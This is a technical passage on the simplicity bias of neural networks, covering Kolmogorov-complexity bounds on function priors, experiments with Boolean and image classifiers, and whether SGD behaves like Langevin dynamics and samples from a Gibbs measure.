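The constant c can be small even for a network with millions of weights, because the program doesn't have to list them. The description "four layers of 1,000 ReLU units with Gaussian weights" specifies most of what the program needs.

No program can compute K(f) for every f, so experimenters replace it with an approximation K̃(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound that Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018:

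P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here a and b depend on the parameter-function map but not on f. The bound holds only if the map is simple compared with its outputs and many weight settings produce the same function. K̃ is mostly a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns that a compression algorithm finds in the string of labels. The constants weaken the bound for small examples, because describing a network could take as many bits as a string of 128 labels.

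### Why there is no matching lower bound

A map that gives all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability satisfies the first bound, since no function needs much more than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the theory does not prove a map is biased, only that any bias must respect the bound. They add that randomly drawn functions usually lie close to the bound. This is also true of the uniform map, where nearly every draw is a complex function with K(f) near 128. Simple functions lie far below the bound but are almost never drawn. Mingard reports that tanh networks with large random weights approach a uniform prior over functions as their depth goes to infinity.

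Solomonoff's prior does have a lower bound. Ray Solomonoff proposed running random bits as a program on a universal computer. The probability of f is then the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output f, where |p| is the length of p. The shortest of these programs has length K(f) and alone contributes 2^(−K(f)), so every simple function is probable. Leonid Levin proved that the sum is also at most a constant times 2^(−K(f)).

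The lower bound fails for a network because a network is not a universal computer. It performs a fixed number of operations on each input, and there may be no compact way to encode the shortest program for f in its weights. Another difference is that anyone can sample the network's prior by drawing weights, but no program can compute Solomonoff's prior, because it is impossible to decide in general which programs finish.

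### A simple function that is hard to represent

Mingard studies a small network whose possible weight settings can be counted. Its inputs are binary, and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden unit switches on when every input with weight 1 is on and every input with weight −1 is off. The network returns 1 if any unit with a nonzero weight is on, but half the time a random sign reverses all the outputs. Apart from this sign, each network corresponds to a logical formula such as "(A and not B) or C", and each nonzero first-layer weight corresponds to one mention of a variable in the formula.

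With four inputs and eight hidden units, the first layer has 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, possible settings. The network returns the value of A if one unit tests A alone and each of the others tests A together with any further conditions, because "A or (A and not B)" is the same as A. These settings alone give the function a prior probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. A short program can compute it by adding up the inputs and checking whether the sum is odd. But changing any one input changes the answer, so each hidden unit has to test all four inputs and can recognise only one of the eight odd patterns. Only the order of the units can vary, which gives 8! settings and a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹. The network is therefore over two million times as likely to compute A as to compute parity.

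When Mingard trained such networks, they could not learn parity, and more training examples made their predictions worse. So simple functions are probable only if "simple" means that this architecture needs few bits of its weights to represent them. Counting weights is not a good substitute for counting bits, because a function that needs one weight to be correct to 30 bits can be as improbable as one that needs 30 weights to have the correct sign.

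### Measurements on Boolean functions

In their 2018 experiment with seven binary inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues also ranked the functions by frequency, and found that the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law:

P(f) = 1/(88.7 × rank of f)

The factor 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. According to this formula, the most probable function has probability 0.011 and the least probable about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of roughly 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, because functions with probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰ are unlikely to appear in a sample of ten billion.

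All the high-frequency functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Frequency also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, so the result did not depend on a single measure of complexity. Changing the prior from Gaussian to uniform, or changing its variance, had very little effect. In a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 weight settings for a convolutional network and recorded the labels each gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The labellings with higher estimated probability had fewer images close to a boundary between classes, which is another sign of simplicity.

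These results did not establish that the bias is the reason why networks generalise, since nobody had changed the bias to see what happened.

### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh networks instead of ReLU networks to change how strongly random weights favor simple functions. When the standard deviation σ of the initial weights is large enough, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then often receive different labels, so random weights give more complicated functions.

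The networks took seven bits as input and had ten layers of 40 units. For each target function, Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with σ = 8 made many more test errors than networks with σ = 1. On very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set did no better than chance.

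The networks with σ = 8 did badly even though they still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions may still be more probable in total, even if each one is much less probable than a simple function.

Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.8K). A function with K = 20 is then 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as probable as one with K = 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with K = 120, so as a group they are about a million times as probable as those with K = 20. If P(f) is instead proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues measured something close to this at σ = 1. Even there, a random draw is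 not especially likely to be simple, because the bias only offsets the greater number of complex functions.

Training data can then determine which level of complexity is most likely. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples. For 64 examples, this chance is 0.0012 if ε = 0.1 and 5 × 10⁻²⁰ if ε = 0.5. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each level by this chance, averaged over the five most accurate functions they had found at that level. The result predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that networks learned.

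They also discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. With σ = 1, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity hardly changed the test error, because the networks rarely produced the additional functions. The uniform learner's error rose steadily as the limit increased.

Increasing σ or the depth also made test errors more common in networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, but changing σ also changes where training starts and how gradients pass through the layers. The successful prediction from the prior makes it less likely that these side effects explain the whole difference. Mingard and colleagues could not make the same calculation for images because those networks are too large.

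### How the architecture sets the preferred complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that produce the bias. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs and evaluated each network on a grid of points, which gives a greyscale picture of its function. They measured complexity by the average frequency of the waves that add up to the picture, and checked the results with measures based on polynomials and compression.

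| Feature of the network | Complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | low at every depth and weight size tested |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | no effect |
| Layer normalisation, which standardises the values in each layer | no longer depends on weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | very low for all activations tested |
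| Gating, which multiplies units' outputs together | higher, even with ReLU |

The rescaling symmetry of ReLU explains why its bias toward simple functions doesn't depend on the size of the weights. For tanh, larger weights change the shape of the function.

Teney and colleagues also built a network without a preference for low frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights control only their sizes and phases. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network does not generalise. A simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular architectures, which researchers may have settled on partly because of that bias.

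Transformers combine components that lower complexity with others that raise it. To see the overall effect, Teney and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-2 one random token and let it generate 100 more, choosing the most probable token each time. Across 1,000 sets of random weights, the sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

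### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Random sampling can measure P(f) only for functions that appear in the sample, so it cannot do so for any useful language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, instead starts from the trained network and measures how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes.

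Scherlis and Belrose treat an altered network as behaving the same as the original if the KL divergence between their output probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs, is at most 0.01. The region they measure contains every point in weight space reachable from the trained weights in a straight line without exceeding this limit.

They then pick a random direction u in weight space and use binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the line leaves the region. In N dimensions, the volume is

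volume = B × average of r(u)^N over all directions

where B is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this is π times the average squared distance. Because flat directions can make this volume infinite, Scherlis and Belrose integrate the density of the Gaussian prior along each line, which gives the probability that random initial weights would fall in the region.

The average volume is hard to estimate from random directions because each direction's length is raised to the power N, the number of weights. In the smallest network tested, with 4,810 weights, a direction 1% longer than another contributes 6 × 10²⁰ times as much to the average. A few very long directions can account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

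For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with semi-axes of length 1 in half the dimensions and 10 in the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. But in almost every random direction, the distance from the center to the edge is close to 1.41, so estimating the volume from a practical number of random directions gives a result that is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵².

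Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by importance sampling. They stretch the random directions toward dimensions where behaviour changes slowly, then divide each result by a factor that corrects for the stretching. For the ellipsoid, multiplying the long dimensions by √10 and dividing the short ones by √10 makes every sample give the exact volume. For a large network, they choose the stretching from averages of squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser (a common variant of SGD) already stores.

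The estimator is correct on average, with or without the stretching, so it can't often overestimate the volume by a large factor. The chance of overestimating it by a factor of 1,000 or more is at most 1 in 1,000. Large underestimates are still common, so the result is in effect a lower bound, and the method that gives the largest estimate is probably the most accurate.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. That is about 39 bits per weight. Storing the 31 million weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes only about a billion bits, so the estimate is longer than the network's shortest description. It can still be useful for comparing networks.

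Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison between two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and the other with the extra loss term that Goldstein and colleagues used to reward mistakes on held-out images. The second network generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume at the end of training. Its volume was smaller even when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, which both networks classified well. Earlier in training, the second network had the larger volume. It fell below the first network's after about 30,000 steps, when the second network's losses on the two kinds of held-out data also diverged.

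This supports the idea that overfitted solutions occupy less of weight space, but it compares only local volumes, while P(f) also includes every other region of weight space with the same behaviour. Relabelling hidden units hardly matters here, since for a layer of 512 units it adds a little over 1,100 to an exponent of minus 360 million. Nobody knows how much volume lies in regions that are not simple rearrangements of the trained weights, or whether the well-generalising network has more of it.

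The error of the estimates is also unknown. If the sampling misses more of one network's volume than of the other's, the comparison could be misleading. The estimates are based on behaviour on a limited set of inputs, and the one for Pythia used only 20 passages of text. Scherlis and Belrose treat low volume as a measure of complexity, so their experiments test whether larger volumes go with better generalisation, not whether they go with shorter programs.

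### Simple and correct

A bias towards simple functions improves predictions only if the target is simple in the same sense. Mingard and colleagues point out that, averaged over all possible targets, their two networks and the uniform learner would do equally badly. The bias can also be too strong. Mingard argues that if probabilities fall faster with rank than in Zipf's law, a learner hardly ever finds the more complex functions and so underfits many targets.

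Teney and colleagues tested ReLU networks on arithmetic with remainders. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum left a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. A short program can compute this rule for any M, but the label alternates more rapidly as M gets smaller. The ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the experimenters scaled up the inputs to each activation, which shifts the bias towards higher frequencies. Other activations failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the target is not sufficient.

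A simpler function can also fit all the training data and still be wrong. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band next to each image of a handwritten digit. In training, both the digit and the colour's intensity predicted the correct output. Networks with a preference for very simple functions relied on the colour, and failed when the experimenters randomised it. Networks with an intermediate preference were best at reading the digit. When both rules fit the training data equally well, the Gibbs measure keeps their prior odds, so a stronger simplicity bias makes the colour rule more likely.

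*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends being suspicious of simple solutions to problems that have gone unsolved for decades, because they may depend on shortcuts, which are superficial features that are reliable only in the training context. Test data from the same source may not reveal this, because it usually contains the same shortcuts. The paper instead uses a low-capacity network to detect them, on the assumption that if such a network does well on a hard problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

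## Whether training by gradient descent samples from a Gibbs measure

When two functions fit the training data equally well, the Gibbs measure keeps their prior odds. Langevin dynamics, a close relative of SGD, samples from a Gibbs measure in the long run. Whether training with SGD also keeps the prior odds depends on how closely the way SGD moves through weight space resembles Langevin dynamics.

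### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics follows the gradient of the full training loss and adds Gaussian noise at every step:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old) + √(2η/b) ξ

Here ξ is a fresh random vector with an independent standard Gaussian component for each weight. To see where this leads, imagine a very large number of copies of a network with one weight, and let ρ(w) be the density of copies at w. The gradient carries copies downhill, and the noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones. For very small steps, with time t measured as the number of steps multiplied by η, the density obeys the Fokker–Planck equation:

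∂ρ/∂t = ∂/∂w [L′(w) ρ + (1/b) ∂ρ/∂w]

The bracket is the net flow of copies towards smaller w. If no copies enter or leave at the ends of the line, the density stops changing only when this flow is zero everywhere. Then ρ′/ρ = −bL′, and integrating gives ρ ∝ exp(−bL). With many weights, the same calculation works for each coordinate. A distribution that the dynamics leaves unchanged is called stationary. Here the stationary distribution is a Gibbs measure.

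This measure contains no prior, because the long-run density does not depend on where the copies started. The reference measure is uniform over weight space. Obtaining a Gaussian prior with variance s² requires adding a pull towards zero, −ηw/(bs²), to each step. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) uses this version and matches the pull to the distribution of the initial weights. Without the pull, even perfect Langevin dynamics would not reproduce function probabilities based on the Gaussian initial distribution.

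The derivation relies on four conditions:

- *Even noise.* The noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. Constant but unequal noise also works if the algorithm multiplies the gradient by the noise's covariance matrix, as Tsipory and colleagues note, but SGD does not do this.
- *A finite partition function.* The flat directions of a ReLU network make Z infinite under a uniform reference measure. A pull towards zero fixes this.
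- *Small steps.* For the loss hw²/2, *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives an average loss of 1/(b(2 − ηh)), whereas the Gibbs measure gives 1/(2b). The result is 5% too high at ηh = 0.1 and twice as high as it should be at ηh = 1, so the error is largest in sharp directions.
- *Enough time.* The density approaches its stationary form only gradually, and barriers in the loss can make this extremely slow.

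### The noise in SGD

SGD adds no noise on purpose. Its randomness comes from the gap between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set. Let C(w) be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and let |B| be the batch size. When the batch is much smaller than the training set, the noise in one step has covariance η²C(w)/|B|. If C(w) were the same number v in every direction and at every point, with no correlation between directions, this would match the Langevin variance 2η/b at

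b = 2|B|/(ηv)

For example, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and v = 1 would give b = 2,000. With 50,000 training examples, the Bayesian value b = n would require a learning rate of 0.004.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a "noise scale" of about ηn/|B| by matching the variance of an SGD step to that of a continuous-time equation. They proposed that too little noise lets SGD settle in sharp minima and too much stops it from reaching deep ones, so each learning rate should have a best batch size. They tested this on a network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The batch size with the highest test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude.

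This result supports treating learning rate and batch size as a single control on the noise. It doesn't show that SGD samples from a Gibbs measure, because the same proportionality would follow even if the noise were very uneven. In the equation Smith and Le use, the two settings appear only through the noise scale, whatever the form of C(w). They state that SGD becomes Langevin dynamics only if C(w) is constant and proportional to the identity matrix.

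In the one-weight model f(x) = wx, the data determine whether the noise is constant. Suppose SGD uses one example at a time and the training set contains two contradictory examples, with outputs 1 and −1 at x = 1. Their gradients are 2(w − 1) and 2(w + 1), so each differs from the average by 2, and the variance is 4 for every w. Now suppose the examples agree, with output 1 at x = 1 and output 2 at x = 2. The gradients are 2(w − 1) and 8(w − 1), and their variance is 9(w − 1)². The noise disappears at w = 1, where the model fits both examples. With a small enough learning rate, SGD converges to this point.

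Large networks that fit their training data resemble the second case. With squared error, the gradient for each example contains the factor y − f_w(x), so it is zero when the network fits that example exactly. SGD without weight decay therefore stops at any weight setting with zero loss. A distribution concentrated on any one of these settings is stationary, so SGD has no unique stationary distribution, and the setting it reaches depends on where it starts and which batches it draws. Under cross-entropy, the gradient noise shrinks as the fit improves but does not vanish, because the loss is never exactly zero at finite weights.

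*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that, without label noise, the strength of each component the network learned ended at a single value, as it would under ordinary gradient descent. With label noise, the distribution of each strength was approximately a Gibbs measure at finite times, though according to the paper it too would probably collapse to a point eventually.

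The noise also varies with direction. The covariance matrix of n gradients has rank at most n − 1, so the noise acts in at most n − 1 independent directions. For 50,000 examples and the smallest network in the table from Zhang and colleagues, this limit is about 4% of the dimensions of weight space. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured ranks between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights in three image classifiers, not counting directions with negligible noise.

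Researchers also disagree about whether the noise is Gaussian. Smith and Le examined the gradient of one weight at initialisation. Its distribution across single examples had two peaks, but averages over batches of 30 were already close to Gaussian. Other researchers have found heavy tails, meaning that very large deviations occur much more often than they would under a Gaussian. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes an unresolved debate about what causes these tails. One proposal is that in language models they come from the very uneven frequencies of words rather than from SGD.

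### When the noise depends on the weight

For a single weight, one can calculate exactly how uneven noise changes the stationary distribution. Let D(w) be the strength of the noise, equal to ηC(w)/(2|B|) for SGD. In the Itô convention, the strength of each random move depends on the weight before the move. This suits SGD, which computes the batch gradient before it updates the weight. The Fokker–Planck equation becomes

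∂ρ/∂t = ∂/∂w [L′ρ + ∂(Dρ)/∂w]

Setting the flow to zero gives (Dρ)′/(Dρ) = −L′/D, and therefore

ρ(w) ∝ (1/D(w)) exp(−∫ L′(w)/D(w) dw)

If D is constant, this is the Gibbs measure with b = 1/D. If D varies, the factor 1/D favours regions with little noise, even where the loss is flat, because the weights leave them slowly. The integral weights the slope at each point according to the noise there, so the density at a minimum depends on both its loss and the noise all along the path to it.

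Suppose the loss has two equally deep wells with the same curvature, separated by a barrier of height 1. The noise is 0.1 on one side of the barrier's peak and 0.2 on the other. The ratio of the masses has three factors:

- Climbing out of the quiet well adds 1/0.1 = 10 to the integral, and descending into the noisy one subtracts 1/0.2 = 5. This favours the quiet well by e⁵, or about 148.
- The factor 1/D favours the quiet well by 2.
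- The density is narrower in the quiet well. Its width is proportional to √D, which multiplies the ratio by √(0.1/0.2) = 0.71.

The quiet well therefore has about 210 times the mass of the noisy one. Under a uniform prior, the Gibbs measure would give them equal mass at any temperature. For the masses to be equal under this noise, the noisy well would have to be 2.07 deep, measured from the top of the barrier, instead of 1. If networks in the two wells compute different functions, the quiet well's function is about 210 times as likely in the long run, although both functions have the same training loss and prior probability.

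Noise that grows with the loss changes the distribution further. According to Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, experiments by Mori and colleagues found that the variance of SGD's noise in deep networks is proportional to the loss. The second one-weight example above has this property, since its variance is 3.6 times its loss. If D = κL for some constant κ, the integral of L′/D is (log L)/κ, and the density becomes a power of the loss:

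ρ(w) ∝ L(w)^(−1 − 1/κ)

With κ = 0.5, halving the loss multiplies the density by 8, whether the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001. A Gibbs measure with b = 100 would multiply the density by about 22,000 in the first case and by 1.1 in the second. If the loss reaches zero at an ordinary quadratic minimum, the power law has an infinite integral near it, so no stationary density exists and the probability collapses onto the minimum.

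### Near a single minimum

The theory is simplest if SGD has already settled near one minimum. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analyse this case under four assumptions. The noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant near the minimum, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian whose covariance Σ satisfies

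ΣH + HΣ = (η/|B|) C

where H is the Hessian at the minimum. If C is a multiple of the identity, Σ is proportional to the inverse of H, which is the Gibbs answer. Other forms of C can give very different results. Suppose that a minimum has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another. With even noise, the variance of the weights is 100 times larger in the flat direction. If the noise covariance is instead proportional to the Hessian, the variances are equal. Real SGD may be closer to this second case. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the noise tends to align with the Hessian, so that it is strongest in sharp directions.

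Mandt and colleagues use the equation to choose the learning rate and batch size that bring the Gaussian as close to the Bayesian posterior as possible. They do not claim that SGD samples from the posterior by default. They say that their assumptions often fail in the early search phase, when SGD is still approaching a minimum. Their result therefore doesn't give the probabilities of different minima, and those are the probabilities that matter if the network computes a different function at each minimum. The last assumption also fails at degenerate minima.

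### Probability that keeps circulating

With one weight, a stationary density requires the probability flow to be zero, but with two or more, probability can circulate while the density stays the same, just as water can circulate in a bowl without changing its level. When Langevin dynamics produces a Gibbs measure, there is no such circulation.

If a minimum has curvature 1 in the first direction and 3 in the second, and the noise acts only along the diagonal between them, each random kick displaces both weights equally. The second weight then returns towards zero three times as fast as the first, so the network follows a curved path back. After a kick in the opposite direction, the path turns around the minimum in the same direction as before. Solving the stationary equation shows that the average flow follows closed ellipses around the minimum. One circuit takes about 3.6/η steps, regardless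 of the strength of the noise.

Chaudhari and Soatto develop a general theory of these currents. They define a potential Φ by writing the stationary distribution as exp(−βΦ), where 1/β = η/(2|B|), so a larger batch lowers the temperature 1/β. They show that the weight distribution evolves to minimise the average of Φ minus 1/β times the distribution's entropy. The Gibbs measure with a uniform prior minimises the same quantity, but with the loss in place of Φ. Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that Φ equals the training loss, up to scale, only when the gradient noise is the same in all directions and at all points in weight space.

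The definition of Φ applies to any stationary density, just as almost any distribution over weights is a Gibbs measure for some loss. The theory's substance is therefore in its claims about Φ and the currents. For these, Chaudhari and Soatto assume that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the circulating part of the motion has no sources or sinks. Two of their general statements are too strong. Uneven noise produces no current when its axes line up with those of a quadratic well, although they state that any uneven noise produces one. Φ can also depend on β, although they state that it does not. For one weight, the formula above gives Φ = ∫L′/D dw + (1/β) log D, with D now measured before multiplying by 1/β, and this depends on β whenever D varies with the weight.

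Chaudhari and Soatto looked for currents in practice by training a small network on reduced images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. They found that the weights remained correlated over long periods and that their movements contained slow components, and they interpret both as signs of loops. Long correlations are weak evidence of loops, because Langevin dynamics also produces them in directions of low curvature. The evidence that SGD's noise is highly uneven is stronger than the evidence that its path circulates.

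### Comparing different minima

Azizian and colleagues study how much time SGD spends near each minimum in the long run, which the analysis near one minimum leaves out. They work with SGD's actual discrete steps and a constant learning rate η. For each pair of critical regions (connected sets where the gradient is zero), they define a quantity B that measures how strongly the noise must push against the gradient on the easiest path from one to the other. The probability of such a transition falls like exp(−B/η).

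Each region then has an energy E, the smallest total cost of a set of transitions through which every other region can reach it. They prove that, for small η, the probability that SGD is near a region is approximately proportional to exp(−E/η). SGD spends nearly all its time near the regions of lowest energy, and exponentially less time near saddle points than near some minimum.

With two wells, the energy of each is the action needed to reach it from the other. In the example with noise 0.1 and 0.2, the energy divided by η is 5 for the quiet well and 10 for the noisy one. The energies therefore make the quiet well e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the noisy one. The full calculation gave 210. The theorem misses the remaining factor of √2 because it determines η times the log-odds only up to a small error. The example also shows why the region of lowest energy need not have the lowest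 loss.

If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in all directions and at all points, E is 2L/σ² up to a constant. The result then matches a Gibbs measure over minima with b = 2/(ησ²), but only in the exponential part. Minima with equal loss have equal energies, so the theorem does not determine the odds between them. For example, two equally deep wells whose widths differ by a factor of ten have odds of 10 to 1 under the Gibbs measure, but η log 10 goes to zero with η, so this difference disappears in the theorem's limit. The volume hypothesis concerns differences of this kind, so the theorem neither supports nor contradicts it.

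When the noise is proportional to both the loss and the curvature, Azizian and colleagues find that flatness matters more than depth. The one-weight formula shows why. The barrier to leaving a well is proportional to (1/κ) log(L_edge/L_min), where L_min is the loss at the bottom of the well, L_edge is the loss at its edge, and κ is proportional to the curvature. Doubling the curvature halves this barrier. Restoring it would require squaring the ratio of the losses, for instance by lowering L_min from 0.01 to 0.0001 when L_edge is 1.

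The theorem assumes a twice-differentiable loss that grows without limit far from the origin, a finite number of critical regions, and noise that acts in every direction at every point. ReLU networks have corners, so their loss is not twice differentiable. The noise assumption fails for ordinary batches whenever a network has more weights than training examples, because of the limit on the rank of C(w). Azizian and colleagues illustrate the theorem on a test function of two variables, where 1,000 simulated runs closely matched the prediction. They call estimating these energies an important open problem.

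### How long it takes to cross a barrier

All these results describe the long run. Langevin dynamics leaves a well only when an unusual series of random moves pushes it over the barrier. The average time this takes grows like exp(barrier height/noise strength), multiplied by a factor that depends on the shape of the well and the barrier. In the two-well example, the exponential is e¹⁰ for leaving the quiet well and e⁵ for leaving the noisy one. In the long run, equal numbers of copies must cross in each direction, so more copies accumulate in the well that is harder to leave.

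The noise strength D is proportional to the learning rate. The table shows what happens to the two wells when the learning rate is halved and halved again.

| Noise in the quiet and noisy wells | Long-run mass ratio, quiet ÷ noisy | Exponential factor in the time to leave the quiet well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 210 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 31,000 | 490 million |
| 0.025 and 0.05 | 690 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

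Halving the learning rate makes the long-run preference much stronger, but it also squares the factor by which a barrier multiplies the waiting time. A run of realistic length would then usually end in whichever well it entered first. Whether this happens in a real network depends on the height of its barriers. At b = 2,000, a barrier of 0.001 in the average loss multiplies the waiting time by about 7, while a barrier of 0.01 multiplies it by about 490 million.

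In the one-weight example from the first section, gradient descent found f in 30% of runs, although f occupied two-thirds of the zero-loss weights. If one adds a little Langevin noise and keeps the weight between 0 and 10, the share of runs at f starts near 30% and approaches two-thirds only after enough runs have crossed the peak between the functions. Someone who stopped the runs early would measure the sizes of the basins of attraction instead of the volumes of the solutions.

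Langevin dynamics can sample functions with the right probabilities without visiting every relabelled copy of a solution, because the copies all compute the same function. Only barriers between regions of weight space that give different functions can make those probabilities wrong.

In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove an exponential law of this kind for the time SGD takes to reach the global minimum from a given start. Their main example is a loss with three valleys in a row. The global minimum is in the left valley, the run starts in the middle one, and the right valley is deeper than the middle. Some runs first fall into the right valley, and these take so long to return that they dominate the average time. The exponent is therefore 2/(ησ²) times the height of the left-hand barrier above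 the bottom of the right valley, rather than above the bottom of the middle one. In 500 simulated runs at each learning rate, the average times fitted this prediction closely.

The learning rate usually falls toward the end of training, which makes crossings rarer still. In the classical version of SGD, the steps shrink to zero on a suitable schedule and the weights converge to a critical region. Azizian and colleagues (2024) explain that which region the weights reach then depends on their initial values, and say they know of no results that give the distribution over these regions.

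### Reaching a low loss before reaching the Gibbs measure

Training can reach a low loss even when crossings are slow. In the two-well example, copies on either side of the barrier quickly reach the bottom of their own well, long before the fraction of copies in each well settles. A proof that the training loss converges therefore does not necessarily show that the weights follow the Gibbs measure.

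The October 2026 paper by Tsipory and colleagues proves a result about the loss. They study Langevin dynamics in continuous time on networks with smooth, bounded activations, squared error and a pull towards zero that matches the initial distribution. Earlier proofs first showed convergence to the Gibbs measure and then deduced that the loss was low, which made the guaranteed rate exponentially slower as the temperature fell. Tsipory and colleagues avoid this step. Their theorem states that the expected training loss at time t is at most

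(initial loss − floor) × exp(−rate × t) + floor

and the rate does not depend on the temperature. For a given set of inputs and a standard network, it is proportional to the width of the layers divided by n. The floor is positive because the noise never stops, and it can be made as small as desired with a large enough b and a wide enough network.

The proof uses an analogue of the second law of thermodynamics, in which the divergence between the distribution of the weights and the stationary distribution never increases. Training starts from the prior, and the stationary distribution is the prior reweighted by exp(−bL), so the distribution of the weights can't move too far from the prior during training. A property that is extremely rare among initial networks must therefore stay rare. Tsipory and colleagues apply this to the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's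 outputs on different training examples. Gradient descent can keep reducing the loss if this matrix's smallest eigenvalue is well above zero. Nearly all sufficiently wide networks meet this condition at initialisation, so nearly all still meet it during training.

The widths required are very large. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a standard network trained on n examples needs about n² units per layer if it has one hidden layer, and n³ if it has more. With 1,000 examples, that is about a million or a billion units per layer. The noise must also be the same in all directions, and Tsipory and colleagues say their model is not meant to reproduce SGD exactly.

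The theorem does not identify the function that training reaches. It allows any bounded labels, including random ones, so a network can meet its bound on the loss while predicting no better than chance on new inputs. If many functions fit the training set, the bound holds whichever of them the network computes.

The inequality behind the theorem does bound the probability of individual functions, because one can apply it to the event that the network computes f. Suppose, for simplicity, that no initial weight setting has a loss above 0.5. Then the probability of f at any time during training is at most exp(0.5b) P(f). At b = 1,000, the factor exp(0.5b) is about 10²¹⁷, so a function with prior probability 10⁻³⁰⁰ has probability at most about 10⁻⁸³ throughout training. For a function with prior probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. Since there is no matching lower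 bound, the inequality can exclude some very improbable functions but cannot determine the odds between two functions that remain possible.

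## Experiments comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones

The theorems about SGD do not determine how often training ends at each function that fits the data. One can measure these frequencies by training the same network many times, then compare them with the functions' probabilities under random sampling.

### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with randomly sampled ones. They used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, which learned to tell even digits from odd ones in 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times, stopping each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, and identified the function it had learned by the labels it gave to 100 test images.

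Guess and check is impractical for the randomly sampled half of the comparison, because random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider, because each output is a sum of small contributions from many hidden units, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is nearly Gaussian. The architecture and the variance of the weights determine the covariance between the outputs for any two inputs, so one can calculate it without sampling weights.

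Conditioning on the training data then takes only matrix algebra. Suppose that under the prior the outputs for two images have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If the first output is 1, the second has mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The chance that the second output is positive, which puts both images in the same class, rises from 50% to 91%.

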